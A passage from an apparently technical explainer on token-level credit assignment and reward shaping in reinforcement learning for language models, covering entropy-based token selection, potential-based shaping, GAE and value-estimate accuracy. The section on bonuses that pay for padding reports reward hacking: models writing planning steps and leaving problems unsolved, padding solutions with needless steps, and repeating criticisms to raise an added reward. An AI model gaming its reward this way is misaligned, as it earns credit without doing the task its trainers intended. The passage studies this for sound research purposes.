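Forced words also add little noise. When the policy chooses between two words, the average squared size of this factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. That is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so most of the noise from harmless words must come from places where the policy has a real choice, such as between two articles or two synonyms.

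In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for the layers inside the network. Under mild assumptions, the size of the gradient from one token lies between two bounds, both proportional to one minus the token's probability. They also measured gradients while a 7-billion-parameter model learned logic puzzles, and found roughly the same proportionality.

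All the tokens share the network's parameters, so updates to other words can change a forced word's probability. When Yang and colleagues updated only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated only those high-probability tokens. In an ordinary update, slightly under half of the high-probability tokens with a positive advantage became more likely, which is no better than chance. So removing the penalty from a forced "of" would not keep its probability fixed.

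The same factor slows the correction of confident mistakes. If the right name scores 0.8 higher on average than the wrong one, the average push toward the right name is 0.8 × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy writes the wrong name. This is 0.2 if the policy writes the wrong name half the time, but only 0.016 if it does so 98% of the time.

### Small words that change the meaning

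The premise that most function words don't affect the score leaves room for exceptions, and "not" is the clearest. Suppose a post says that a ticket is not refundable. After "The ticket is", the policy writes "not" with probability 0.75 and "refundable" with probability 0.25. As in the example of the meeting, a reader accepts an accurate summary nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten. The value before the choice is

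0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

so "not" has an advantage of +0.2 and "refundable" has an advantage of −0.6. The wrong summary contains no false function word to penalize, because the error is a missing "not". The blame falls on "refundable", which took its place, although the same word is correct in "The ticket is not refundable".

"No" works in the same way in "The scan showed no damage". "But" can matter even before the sentence has stated anything false. After "She apologized, but", a policy will probably generate a reason the quarrel continued, whereas after "She apologized, and" it may generate that the couple made up. If the post is about a quarrel that never ended, "but" raises the expected score.

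The choice of article can also change a summary's meaning. If a post describes three job offers, the summary "I turned down an offer" may be accurate, but "I turned down the offer" suggests that there was only one, which would mislead a reader giving the writer job advice. But in "The meeting is on Monday", replacing "The" with "Our" would probably change nothing that a labeler cares about.

A small word may also affect the outcome without changing the meaning, because the policy has learned to continue differently after it. Bigelow and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which "Billy woke up in a" leads to a story about a summer holiday and "Billy woke up in the" leads to science fiction. To test for such effects in GPT-3.5, they went through each position in a response and tried every alternative token that was among the ten most probable and had a probability of at least 5%. They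 generated 30 continuations from each alternative and recorded the final answers. This took about a million tokens per response, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

They found abrupt shifts in the distribution of final answers in 27% of responses to school mathematics problems, 43% of responses to a general knowledge test and 7% of short stories. The tokens responsible included names and numbers, but also a choice between "that" and "who". In one mathematics problem, an opening parenthesis before an unnecessary detail made $3,528 the most likely answer, while an alternative token made $504 the most likely. The correct answer was 21, so a token can change the answer completely and still have an advantage close to zero, because both answers are wrong.

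The same word can also behave differently within one kind of text. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) took 400 mathematical solutions, told the model that each was brilliant and correct, or terrible and wrong, and measured how much the probability of each token changed. "The" was the most common token among the large increases, but it was also among the ten most common tokens whose probability hardly changed. The full stop appeared in both groups too, usually ending a sentence when the change was large and marking a decimal when it was small. These changes measure a token's sensitivity to the added comment, which isn't the same as its effect on the score, but they do show that a list of words is too crude to separate a token's different uses.

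### Training only on the decision points

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for decision points by measuring entropy. The entropy at a position is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possible next tokens. It is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Wang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, answer competition mathematics problems, and they calculated the entropy for more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for about half of them and above 0.672 for only 20%.

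The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "because", "unless", "since" and "thus", along with "wait", "suppose" and "assume". Several of these are function words. Such tokens often determine where the reasoning goes next, so Wang and colleagues call them forks. The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

They then trained three models with a variant of GRPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The selected tokens in a text still shared one advantage, so the experiment tested which tokens to train on, not how to divide the score among them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

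| Model size (parameters) | Six tests, all tokens | Six tests, top 20% | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 63.5 |

Leaving out the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy made almost no difference to the smallest model and improved the larger ones. Training the smallest model on only that 80% made it much worse. Wang and colleagues think the high-entropy tokens help because they keep the policy trying different lines of reasoning. Leaving out the low-entropy tokens also made answers longer. The largest model's average answer on AIME 2024 grew from about 9,600 tokens to 12,200, and some of the gain may come from that extra reasoning.

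Matching full training with a fifth of the tokens is not very surprising, because even a random fifth does nearly as well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained on a random 20% of tokens and kept 97.8% of the accuracy of full training. In a separate comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 34.4% with all tokens, 34.4% with only the high-entropy ones and 33.7% with a random fifth. One reason, given in *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026), is that a random subset of tokens, suitably reweighted, gives an unbiased estimate of the full GRPO gradient. Better evidence that high-entropy tokens are special is that training on them alone improved results in the larger models, while training on only the other tokens failed.

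High entropy means the policy is undecided, but the choice may not matter. In the two-token example, the article and the fact both have an entropy of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.672 would keep both. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most high-entropy tokens only vary the phrasing, and fewer than 10% help plan the reasoning. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy are mainly routine terms such as "sqrt" and formatting symbols, while words such as "But" and "Perhaps" are more common among the 1% with the lowest probability.

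In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) separate the entropy at each position into three parts: whether to write a connective or formatting token at all, which one to write, and which other token to write instead. The first two parts accounted for 26–41% of the top 20% of positions by entropy in models that had trained heavily on mathematics or learned from a stronger reasoning model. A position can therefore have high entropy when the model is uncertain only about whether to begin with "So". But in one reasoning model, the choice of connective carried measurable information about the next substantive word.

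Low-entropy tokens can be harmful too. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that some are overconfident hallucinations. If a policy is almost certain of a false name, training only on high-entropy tokens would leave that name out of the update. Cheng and colleagues used extra rollouts to estimate how much each token helped, and compared the estimates for tokens that GRPO had made more likely with those for tokens it had made less likely. The gap was widest among the top 40% of tokens by entropy and narrower in smaller, higher-entropy subsets, so the most uncertain tokens were not the most informative.

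Le, Bui and colleagues (2025) had success with nearly the opposite emphasis. In *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping*, they gave more weight to high-probability tokens, such as operators and brackets, where one error can ruin a solution. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 39% to 63%, while the reverse weighting did about as well as plain GRPO.

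*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. High-entropy positions often contain low-probability tokens, which are useful for exploration but can destabilize training if they get too much weight. The number of updates per batch may also matter. Wang and colleagues made 16, enough for clipping to remove part of the low-probability tokens' contribution.

A more direct method is to change a token and see how the output changes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) substitutes another likely token and generates several continuations, so that a choice between "company" and "company's" isn't mistaken for a decision point. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) hides a token and measures how far the model's predicted answer shifts, although this compares the token with a gap instead of another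 word.

Substitution can give different results for two uses of "the" in the same summary, as it should, because a token's share of the blame depends on how it affects the expected score in its context. A rule that exempted all function words would leave a false "no" unpenalized and still penalize a harmless choice between two synonyms.

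## What reward shaping means and what it leaves unchanged

Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way when the main score arrives only at the end. The idea is much older than training language models. The danger is that the learner may collect the added rewards instead of doing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

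Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a numerical example. Every step earns −1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. A bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction raises that step's reward to +2, while a step back still earns −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 point each time it goes one step forward and one step back, and it can repeat this forever.

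The slides explain a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which found a form of bonus without this flaw. Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and a step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ earns an extra

F = γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a step that raises the potential by 3 earns 3 and the step back loses 3, so a round trip earns nothing. In the strict sense, reward shaping means adding payments of this form and no others. For a language model the states are prefixes and γ is 1, so each token earns the potential of the prefix after it minus the potential of the prefix before it.

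### Why the best policy stays the same

Take a text of T tokens with one final score. The prompt is s₁ and the finished text is sₜ₊₁ at t = T, or s(end) for short. The shaping payments add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s(end)) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s(end)) − Φ(s₁)

because the sum telescopes, just as the value differences did. The text's total reward is therefore its score, plus the potential of the finished text, minus the potential of the prompt. The policy does not choose the prompt. If the potential is zero for every finished text, all the texts that the policy could write for that prompt lose the same amount, Φ(s₁), and the gaps between their scores stay as they were.

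The average reward of every policy also falls by that same amount, so shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies. This matters because training always stops short of the best policy. The argument also holds with KL penalties, because they are part of the original reward and the shaping terms still cancel.

The potential can be a bad guess. Suppose an engineer gives a potential of 1 to every unfinished summary that names a day, and 0 to everything else. "The meeting is on Friday" then earns 1 at "Friday" and loses 1 at the end-of-text token. The bonus is misleading because the wrong day would earn it too, but the loss at the end cancels it, so it can't change which summary is best.

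Reward shaping could change which summary the policy learns to write if the potential stayed at 1 when the text ended. A summary with the wrong day, which a hurried reader scores at 0.1 on average, would then total 1.1. An accurate summary that mentioned no day would average 0.9, so the policy would learn to name a wrong day rather than none.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a starker example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without a discount, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward. Removing only the last shaping reward doesn't solve the problem, because the same gap in potential could occur one step earlier. The potential has to be zero in the state where an episode ends, even if that state has a different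 potential in episodes that pass through it.

For a summarizer with a 48-token limit, this includes summaries cut off at the limit. Such a summary is a finished text with its own score, so its potential must also be zero. But when the software merely interrupts a rollout, the value network's estimate stands in for the rewards still to come, as Shen and colleagues explain.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a bonus that is not a difference of potentials can change the best policy in some task, unless one assumes more about the task. For example, the bicycle can return to a place it has already visited, and if the bonuses over the round trip add up to more than zero, they cannot be differences of a potential.

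Every token makes a text longer, so a text can't return to an earlier prefix. Any scheme of per-token bonuses can therefore be written as a difference of potentials, where the potential of each prefix is the sum of the bonuses received so far. So for language models, the converse rules out little until the text ends. Whether a bonus is safe depends on whether that sum is subtracted from the reward at the end.

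### The value function as the potential

If the potential is zero at the end of the text, the shaped rewards from token t onward add up to the original return minus Φ(sₜ), which is the same as subtracting a baseline. When a policy-gradient method weights each token by its return, strict shaping therefore changes the noise in the updates but not their average.

Shaping can be worse than using the plain return. In the meeting example, the plain return has an average square of 0.6. If the potential of "The meeting is" were 5, the weight on the next token would be −4 or −5, and its average square would be 19.6. Shaping works well only when the potential is close to the return the policy can expect.

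Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes a similar point about learners that store an estimated value for every action. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its initial estimates. Shaping rewards therefore supply prior knowledge, and they speed up learning only to the extent that this knowledge is correct.

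Ng and colleagues suggested approximating the value function of the best policy. One of their test problems was a grid in which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and every step had a reward of −1. Dividing a square's distance from the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps left, so they used minus that number as their estimate of the square's value.

If the potential is the true value function of the current policy, each token's shaped reward is its advantage. For the "Friday" summary, the shaped rewards are the same seven differences as before, which total −0.6. If the policy writes "Monday" instead and scores 1, the original rewards are six zeros and a 1, and the shaped rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, +0.3, 0 and +0.1, which total +0.4. Both totals are 0.6 lower than the original scores, so the gap between the two summaries is still 1.

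Shaping with the best policy's value function gives different rewards from shaping with the current policy's. The best policy would always write "Monday", so the value before the day is 0.9, and the shaped reward is 0 for "Monday" and −0.8 for "Friday". With the current policy's values, the rewards are +0.3 and −0.5. The reward for "Monday" is 0.8 higher in both cases, so by the usual baseline argument the average update at that position is the same.

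Schulman and colleagues describe the gain in terms of delay. They define the response to an action as the change it makes to the expected reward at each later step:

χ(l) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, yₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ]

where l counts the steps after the action and E stands for the average. With the original rewards, the response to "Friday" is zero at "Friday" and at the full stop, and −0.5 at the end-of-text token, two steps later. With shaped rewards, it is −0.5 at "Friday" itself and zero afterwards. The responses add up to the advantage either way, but shaping has moved all of it to the token responsible.

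Shaping with any potential leaves the true advantages unchanged, because it subtracts the potential of the current prefix from both the action value and the value. An algorithm that knew every advantage exactly would gain nothing from shaping. Shaping is useful because real algorithms have to estimate advantages from samples, and an effect is easier to detect when it appears immediately than when it appears hundreds of tokens later.

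### GAE as shaping with an extra discount

Schulman and colleagues show that generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is the same as shaping the rewards with the estimated value function and then adding up the shaped rewards with an extra discount of λ per token.

At λ = 0.95, for example, "The" in the "Friday" rollout gets its −0.48 from two later shaped rewards, −0.5 four tokens on and −0.1 six tokens on:

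0.95⁴ × (−0.5) + 0.95⁶ × (−0.1) = −0.48

Discounting usually changes what a learner aims for. Suppose we discount the original score by a factor of 0.99 per token. A 20-token summary with a score of 1 would be worth 0.83 at its first token, while a better 40-token summary with a score of 1.1 would be worth only 0.74. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out this preference for short texts and suggest that it might serve as a simple control on length.

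Discounting shaped rewards has no such effect if the values are right. The shaped rewards after "The" are the advantages of later tokens, so they average zero, and shrinking them reduces noise without weakening the signal.

When the value function is wrong, the extra discount leaves an error in the credit that tokens receive. Suppose the network's estimate becomes 0.2 too high as soon as the policy writes some stock phrase, and returns to the correct value ten tokens later. The last token of the phrase gets an undeserved +0.2, followed by a correction of −0.2. At λ = 1 the two cancel. At λ = 0.95 the correction is discounted to −0.12 when it is applied to the phrase, leaving an undeserved +0.08 in every rollout. At λ = 0 the whole 0.2 remains.

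The invariance proof therefore covers the shaping in GAE but not the extra discount. When λ is below 1, the value network's errors can act as small bonuses that later terms don't fully cancel. The potential also changes as the network trains, but Grześ notes that earlier work extended the guarantee to changing potentials under fairly mild conditions.

### Other things that go by the same name

People who train language models use "reward shaping" more loosely. Yang and colleagues define it as changing the reward to speed up learning or encourage desired behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy", and list rewards for length, format, style, grammar and progress through a problem. Most of these are not differences of potentials that return to zero, and many are meant to change the final policy. Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats reward shaping as a neighbouring topic,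 since an added reward need not indicate which action was responsible for the outcome. Shaping with the value function is an exception, because each added reward then estimates how much an action contributed to the outcome.

A length penalty changes the objective. If one summary scores 0.05 more than another but its length penalty is 0.1 larger, the ranking reverses. The designer may want this. Some training recipes for reasoning models give no reward to answers over a length limit, and others use a penalty that grows with the number of tokens over the limit.

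Format rewards are less clear-cut. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a mathematics reward that deducts 0.5 when the final answer is not in a box. Only a text with the right number in the box gets the full reward of 1, so the deduction doesn't affect the best texts. It does change the ranking of the others, because a flawed solution with a box can now score higher than a somewhat better one without a box.

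The KL penalty changes the best policy, even though it is applied token by token. Suppose only two summaries of a post are possible, the starting model writes each half the time, and they score 1 and 0.9. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the first. With the penalty and a β of 0.05, the best policy writes the two in proportion to e^(1/0.05) and e^(0.9/0.05), or 88% and 12% of the time. The score minus the penalty is then 0.97 for both, and shifting further toward the better summary would increase the average penalty more than the average score. The penalty doesn't indicate which tokens improved the summary. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a regularizer that carries no information about how to raise the score.

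Multiplying all final scores by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy if the score is the only reward, but it does if there is also a KL penalty. In the two-summary example, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, and the better summary's share rises from 88% to 98%. This affects Chan and colleagues' method, which divides the score among tokens according to the reward model's attention. They present it as potential-based shaping, but their potential ends at the full score instead of zero, so adding the token rewards to the original reward doubles the total. The best policy for the score alone stays the same because doubling is a positive rescaling, not because the added rewards cancel. They also offer a weighted version that keeps the total constant.

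Adding a constant to every final score also leaves the best policy unchanged, with or without the KL penalty. But adding a positive constant to the reward for each token favors longer texts. Schulman and colleagues deliberately used this kind of bonus with their walking robot, giving it an extra 0.2 at every time step. Without the bonus, the robot might have learned to end each episode as quickly as possible to avoid the penalties for effort and impact.

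Tan and Pan (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, use the term "reward shaping" for something further from the original. GRPO-style training gives every token of a correct answer the same reward of 1. Their method, GTPO, keeps part of that reward fixed and makes the rest depend on the entropy at the token's position, relative to the entropy at the same position in the other correct answers. If the two parts are weighted equally and the tenth tokens of two correct answers have entropies of 0.6 and 0.2, those tokens get rewards of 1.25 and 0.75. Tokens in wrong answers get 0.

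The two rewards still add up to 2, and Tan and Pan argue from this fixed total that the average update changes in size but not in direction, though they acknowledge that the argument is approximate. A fixed group total is also a weaker property than that of strict shaping, which changes the total of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Here, one correct answer gains what another loses.

The entropy weights determine which positions count most in the update. The entropy depends on the prefix and not on the token the policy picks, so at any one position the update still tends to favour tokens that lead to correct answers. But all positions share the same parameters, and where improving one position makes another worse, the uncertain positions now carry more weight. The updates may therefore no longer follow the gradient of the average score.

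Tan and Pan's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model fit this reading. Entropy and answer length both rose compared with the baseline. The first version of the method became more accurate on hard problems and less accurate on easy ones. They attribute the drop on easy problems to relying too heavily on entropy, so they capped the entropy-weighted reward and added a length penalty, which changes the objective more explicitly.

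### When bonuses pay for padding

Suppose a trainer wants summaries to stay on topic and adds 0.1 for every on-topic sentence. A one-sentence summary of a short post scores 0.9. Each further sentence repeats the first, which lowers the score by 0.05 because readers dislike repetition. The last column of the table shows what happens if the trainer subtracts the total bonus at the end-of-text token.

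| On-topic sentences | Score | Bonus | Total | Total with the bonus taken back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

Each extra sentence gains 0.1 and loses 0.05, so the best strategy is to pad the summary up to the length limit. Accuracy also soon stops mattering. Without a length limit, eleven on-topic sentences with a score of zero would total 1.1 and beat the good one-sentence summary.

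Taking the bonus back turns it into strict shaping, with 0.1 times the number of on-topic sentences as the potential. Each on-topic sentence still brings an immediate reward, but one sentence is again the best length. If staying on topic has value that the score doesn't measure, the trainer has to change the score, because a bonus that cancels out won't teach the model to stay on topic.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) document a language model exploiting rewards of this kind. They trained three base models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the finished text. They had trained the reward model on PRM800K, a large set of human judgements about whether individual steps were correct. The usual return is the sum of the rewards for all remaining steps.

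The paper gives the rewards for each step of one nine-step rollout. In the first three steps, the model thinks about how to approach the problem, and in the other six it carries out the solution. The thinking steps earned 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, or 2.71 in total. The solution steps earned 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, or −0.17 in total. The whole text therefore earned 2.54, less than if the model had stopped after thinking.

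Without the baseline and the KL penalty, which the printed example also omits, the returns at the three thinking steps are 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so the update raises the probabilities of those steps. The return is negative at all six solution steps, even the two that the process reward model rated highly, because the penalties on later steps outweigh the rewards for those two. Cheng and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to write the thinking and leave the problem unsolved, and that training collapsed almost from the start.

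Their remedy is to replace the sum with a minimum. The return at any step up to the worst one is the reward of that worst step, and steps after it get zero. A model can no longer build up reward by adding steps that score well. With this change, training on step rewards performed as well as training on checked final answers, with about 30% as many updates. The minimum changes the policy's objective to making its worst step as good as possible, so it is not shaping. The researchers also saw models shrink their solutions to a single step or to none, and had to adjust the baseline to prevent one form of this.

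When the step rewards are the only rewards, their sum is the whole objective, so the example strictly shows a bad objective and not a bonus that spoiled a good one. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward closer to a bonus. A process reward model gave a verdict y of 1 or 0 on the whole solution and marked k of its n steps as correct, and the solution earned

0.6 y + 0.4 (k/n)

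Models trained on this formula began to break simple operations into needless extra steps. Because the formula takes an average, adding steps does not in itself raise the reward, but it reduces the effect of a mistake. A failed solution with one wrong step in five receives a reward of 0.32, while one with the same mistake among twenty steps receives 0.38. Another formula from the same researchers pushed models toward solutions with only one step.

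A model can exploit an added reward simply by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to judge answers, with a separate reward for how closely its written criticisms matched human ones. Late in training, it began repeating the same criticisms, and its reward for criticisms rose while its reward for the final judgement fell. This stopped after the researchers instructed the system that compared the criticisms to check for repeats first.

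The mathematics reward in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* has a similar fix. The models tended to repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, so the reward deducts 0.3 from a solution that keeps repeating steps without reaching the exact answer. A fixed deduction works only if the repetition gains less than the amount deducted. If repetition raised a solution's partial credit from 0.1 to 0.5, the solution would still score 0.2 after the deduction, which is more than the 0.1 it would have earned without repeating.

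## How accurate value functions are, and what better ones achieve

Errors in a value function put credit on the wrong tokens, so its benefit depends on its accuracy. Researchers can measure that accuracy by sampling many endings for a prefix, scoring them and comparing the average score with the value network's estimate. On mathematics problems, such checks show that the estimates of ordinary value networks often don't distinguish helpful steps from useless ones.

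### Why a value network is hard to train

As in the "Friday" example, every prefix of a text has the final score as its training target, even those that end before the mistake. A 1,000-token solution therefore provides 1,000 training examples but only one observed outcome.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) divides the value network's task into two parts. The network has to infer what scores well, which in mathematics means working out the right answer, and predict how the policy will continue. A reward model only has to do the first. For example, when a solution has just dropped a minus sign, the value of that prefix is high if the policy usually checks its work and finds such mistakes, and low if it doesn't.

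A value network can reduce its training error considerably by learning only which problems the policy tends to get right. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated this ability from the ability to judge a particular attempt. They trained a critic together with a 4-billion-parameter policy and measured how often the critic gave a correct solution a higher value than an incorrect one, which random guessing would do half the time. Given the first 256 tokens of each solution, the critic ranked the correct one higher in about 96% of pairs. When both solutions were attempts at the same problem, its success rate was near chance on the earliest prefixes, 60% after 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096.

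An estimate of a problem's difficulty is a good baseline, but it can't help to locate a mistake. The difficulty is the same before and after every token, so it cancels out when one value is subtracted from the next.

### Estimating values by finishing the text many times

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaced the value network with sampling. After the policy has written a solution, it generates new continuations, normally nine, from a prefix of that solution. A program checks each final answer, and the fraction of right answers is the estimated value of the prefix. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. The policy does not train on the extra continuations.

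An average over random samples like this is called a Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased for any K, even 1, so repeated estimates would average out to the true value. The standard deviation of a single estimate is

√( V(1 − V) / K )

where V is the true value. With nine continuations this is 0.17 when the policy succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

One of the paper's examples asks for a/b, given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is a pure imaginary number. From the problem alone, the policy has a 0.4 chance of success. It first writes that it will expand the left-hand side, which leaves the chance at 0.4. Writing the correct expansion, (2a + 7b) + (−7a + 2b)i, raises it to 1.0. The chance stays there for the remaining three steps, which set the real part to zero and solve for a/b. The expansion therefore has an advantage of +0.6, and the other four steps have an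 advantage of 0.

Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted the advantages of many steps in solutions to competition problems and found that most were close to zero. This supports the view that most of a text has little effect on its score, at least in mathematics.

To save computation, VinePPO estimates one advantage per reasoning step and gives it to every token in the step. Steps usually end at a line break or a punctuation mark. In the example, each bracket and plus sign in the expansion gets the full +0.6. The method can avoid penalizing the words in a harmless step, but it doesn't distinguish between the words within a decisive step.

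### How far off the value network was

To test their estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each prefix and treated the average as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the average error was 0.03 for VinePPO and 0.11 for the value network in ordinary PPO. The baselines in two critic-free methods, GRPO and RLOO, differed from the true values by an average of 0.15 and 0.18, respectively. Both methods use one baseline for a whole solution, so the baseline stays the same when the value changes.

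Most true advantages are close to zero, so an error of 0.11 can easily hide them. The network also rated some nearly hopeless prefixes as promising, and some promising ones as nearly hopeless. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble those in the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

The VinePPO paper then tested whether the value network gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix. For most of training, the network's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing. Ranking the steps by VinePPO's estimates identified the best one with high accuracy.

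The same network had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, so it looked well trained by this standard measure, which is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. The result in *Unlocking the Critic* suggests how both findings can be true. If much of the variation comes from differences between problems, a network can explain most of it and still fail to rank the next steps within one solution.

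Better value estimates also led to better policies. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Before RL | RLOO | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
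| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

Both models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, and their solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens. At these lengths, even PPO's inaccurate value network beat uniform credit in every row, though only barely in the second. However, the researchers tuned PPO more thoroughly than GRPO and RLOO.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's lead over PPO to more accurate values, because the two methods shared all settings except those for the advantages. But the methods also used their values differently. PPO did best with λ = 1, where the network serves only as a baseline for the final score, while VinePPO took the difference between neighbouring values, as PPO would at λ = 0. A second experiment isolates the effect of accuracy better, because it changed only the number of continuations sampled from each prefix. On MATH,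 the smaller model reached 19.9% with one continuation, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

### What the continuations cost

Sampling continuations made VinePPO's training steps much slower than PPO's. On MATH, the average step took 380 seconds instead of 80 for the smaller model, and 583 instead of 312 for the larger one. But the policy improved more with each step, so VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many steps and a third of the time for the smaller model, and in about a third as many steps and two-thirds of the time for the larger one. VinePPO also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that PPO's value network and its optimizer take up for a 7-billion-parameter model.

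The number of tokens to generate rises steeply with the length of the text. A continuation covers half of the text on average, so K continuations from each of S prefixes of a T-token text take about K × S × T/2 tokens. For a 10,000-token solution with 100 steps, nine continuations per step would take 4.5 million tokens, or 450 times the length of the solution. Nine continuations at every token would take 450 million. The solutions in the VinePPO experiments were short enough to keep the amount of sampling manageable.

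In the comparison with critic-free methods, every method used 64 training rollouts per problem, not counting the continuations. GRPO and RLOO used groups of eight, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have gained from using the same computation for larger groups.

### Noise from re-feeding a prefix

VinePPO assumes that feeding a prefix back to the model restores the state the model was in when it first wrote the prefix, which is only approximately true. While the model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them for later tokens. When a prefix is fed back, the software recomputes these results in bulk and adds the numbers in a different order, so rounding makes the next-token probabilities slightly different. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change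 too.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model had a close second choice, Matteson sampled four continuations after the original token and four after the alternative, and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit. Matteson calculated each estimate three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming from the stored results and once by re-feeding the prefix.

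In the main test, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the credit's sign (positive, negative or zero) differed between the two resumed runs for 15% of the tokens that had nonzero credit in at least one run. Re-feeding raised this share to 34%. Across six configurations with three models, re-feeding raised it by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value. In the main test, only 4% of estimates switched between positive and negative after re-feeding.

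The average change in credit was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Re-feeding therefore does little harm to a training method that averages over many tokens. It matters more for picking out the critical tokens in a text. Matteson selected the tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Of the tokens selected with or without re-feeding, 68% were selected in both cases. Between two resumed runs, the overlap was 84%.

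The differences disappeared when Matteson used software that always adds the numbers in the same order. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) reports that rebuilding the prefix one token at a time, as the model does when it generates text, also works. The continuation then matched the original token for token in all 200 cases tested.

Reproducing an estimate exactly doesn't make it more accurate, though, because identical software and seeds repeat the same sampling error. Only more continuations reduce that error. With four continuations after each token, sampling alone can give the difference between consecutive estimates a standard deviation of 0.35.

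When a model works as an agent, the prefix may not contain everything that affects the outcome. Zhang points out that neither re-feeding the text nor resuming from the model's stored results restores an external environment. If the agent has since deleted a file, continuations from an earlier prefix are fair samples only if someone restores the file first.

### A critic that compares other attempts

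Manvi and colleagues kept the value network but gave it more information. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem from the policy and marked each one right or wrong. When the value network estimates the values along one solution, its input also includes other solutions to the same problem and whether each was right. They call this in-context value learning.

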